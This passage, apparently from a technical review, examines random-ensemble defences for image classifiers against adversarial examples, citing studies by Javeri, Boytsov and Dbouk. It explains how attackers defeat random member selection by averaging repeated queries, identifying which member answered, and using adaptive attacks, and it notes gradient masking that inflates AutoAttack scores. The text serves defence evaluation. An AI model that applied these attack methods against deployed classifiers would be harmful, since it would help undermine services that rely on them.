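An attacker can send the same image repeatedly and average the answers. If the service draws one member uniformly and returns its probabilities, the expected answer is

$$\mathbb E_i\big[p_k^{(i)}(x)\big] = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M p_k^{(i)}(x)$$

When members are selected at random for each query, the expected probabilities are exactly the output of a fixed ensemble that averages probabilities. An attacker who instead averages the differences $\log p_y - \log p_j$ gets the margins of a fixed ensemble that averages logits, and this also works for Vo's random subsets. If the service returns only labels, repeated queries reveal the vote shares. Anyone willing to make enough queries can therefore attack the corresponding fixed ensemble, and randomness does not remove any of that ensemble's adversarial examples.

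Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, make this objection to randomised defences in general, arguing that attackers can average over the noise or raise their query budget as long as the scores remain meaningful. Their own defence changes the returned scores to try to point the attacker in a wrong direction.

They also prove a theorem about a service that answers each query with one of two score functions, $f$ with probability $p$ and $\tilde f$ otherwise. This is random selection from two members. After $T$ steps of gradient estimation, their bound on the slope that the attacker still has left to descend is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ times the square root of

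$$p + q\,a^2 + 2pq\,b^2 \qquad\text{with } q = 1-p$$

$a$ is the steepest slope of $\tilde f$ divided by that of $f$, and $b$ is the largest disagreement between the two functions divided by a small constant that limits how much the attacker's probing blurs the loss. The last term comes from the random switching and vanishes if one function answers every query. With $p=1/2$, equally steep functions ($a=1$) and $b=10$, the attacker needs 51 times as many steps to reach the same bound. This matches the earlier calculation for two members.

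The bound still goes to zero as $T$ grows. It limits a mixture of the squared slope of $f$ and the inner product of the two functions' gradients. If the gradients broadly agree, as those of ordinary networks do, both parts are positive and the attacker eventually reaches a point where $f$ is nearly flat. That point need not be an adversarial example, so the theorem does not guarantee a successful attack. Javeri and colleagues avoid this convergence by making the inner product negative, and the effect is greatest when they return the misleading scores on every query, without any randomness.

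The attacker can also try a new direction with every query instead of repeating queries, and let the errors cancel as they add up the results. Expectation over transformation (EOT), a standard white-box method, similarly samples several members and follows the mean of their exact gradients. *GradDiv* (2021) describes EOT as a kind of transfer attack that uses the averaged classifier as a surrogate, and attributes its success to how well adversarial examples transfer among the sampled members.

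### Telling the members apart

The attacker may not need to average when the service draws one member at a time and returns exact scores. In the two-member example, the members' margins are 0.05 apart, and a small step changes each by only about 0.005. The answers therefore fall into two separate groups, and the attacker can tell which member produced each answer. They can then compare each new answer with that member's earlier answer for the original image, which removes the error caused by the members' disagreement.

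With ten members, an attacker needs only about 29 queries on average to see every member's answer to the original image. After that, each query gives a clean slope for one random member. The slopes still differ among members, so the attacker needs more directions than against one network. In the linear model, two members with a cosine of 0.25 between their gradients raise the number of directions needed by a factor of 1.6, far below 51. Greater disagreement among members makes naive slope estimates worse but also makes the members easier to identify.

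Subsets are harder to recognise because there are so many of them. Drawing five from ten networks with replacement gives 2,002 combinations, and drawing five from 40 gives more than a million. Farshadfar and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the outputs so that repeated queries never return exactly the same scores. But a little noise would leave the two groups visible, and enough noise to hide the slopes would protect a single network too. Neither Vo nor Farshadfar and colleagues tested an attack that sorts or averages the answers, so it is unknown how much effort it would take to beat their defences.

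### High scores under standard attacks

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, show how misleading standard tests of random ensembles can be. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an existing classifier and trained only that network, very slowly, for at most one pass through the data. The combined model kept its clean accuracy, and 50 steps of PGD with five restarts reduced it by only a few points. But an attack designed to bypass the image-cleaning network succeeded nearly every time, so the apparent robustness was gradient masking.

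Square Attack and a version of PGD that estimates gradients from queries were partly effective against single models of this kind. Boytsov and colleagues combined three such models and picked one at random to answer each query, and this easily defeated both attacks. They estimate that these random ensembles came close to the best published accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. An adaptive attack reduced the ensembles' accuracy to practically zero.

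The gap remained large when the ensemble's classifiers were adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, that ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under the adaptive attack.

The members in these headline results have defenses of their own, and the adaptive attacker knew their architecture and weights. A query attacker knows neither, so the experiment doesn't show how many queries would break the ensembles. It does show that random selection can keep Square Attack from finding adversarial examples even when they exist for almost every image. This casts doubt on the earlier comparison of encrypted vision transformers, where random selection kept accuracy far higher than the fixed ensemble did, because that comparison also relied on AutoAttack and Square Attack.

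Part of the problem is how people use AutoAttack. According to Boytsov and colleagues, when it detects a randomised classifier, it prints an easily missed warning and recommends a version that contains only gradient attacks. Those attacks can fail against masked gradients. Researchers can also create a randomised classifier by accident if they leave a network in training mode, so that it keeps switching off random units.

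Averaging over members is not always the best way to attack a random ensemble either. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that PGD on the averaged output can make these ensembles look more robust than they are. They built a white-box attack for random ensembles, ARC, and found the ensembles more vulnerable to it than a single adversarially trained network. This fits the geometric example, in which some answers go wrong well before the average does.

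### Whether more queries are enough

Defenders can accept all of this and reply that they only set out to make attacks require more queries, since an adversarial example does no harm if the attacker never finds it. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues say they base their evaluation on this increase in queries, and Javeri and colleagues hope to make attacks require more queries than the attacker can make.

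Random selection takes less computation per query than averaging. A fixed ensemble that averages five networks runs all five on every query, and by the earlier estimate it makes Square Attack need about 2.2 times as many queries. A service that picks one of the five at random runs only one network per query, although it still has to train and store all of them. In the worked example, random selection makes a naive NES attacker need 51 times as many directions. A longer step reduces that factor to 3, but if the service limits every user to 1,000 queries, even a factor of 3 could keep the attack from succeeding on many images.

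Random selection is less accurate for honest users than averaging. On CIFAR-10, one of Vo's ordinary networks drawn at random was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for averaging the outputs of all ten. Users may also get different labels if they submit the same picture more than once.

The added queries also matter only to attackers who have to search. An attacker with surrogates as good as Zimmer and Karame's could expect the first query to succeed against most of the members the service might draw.
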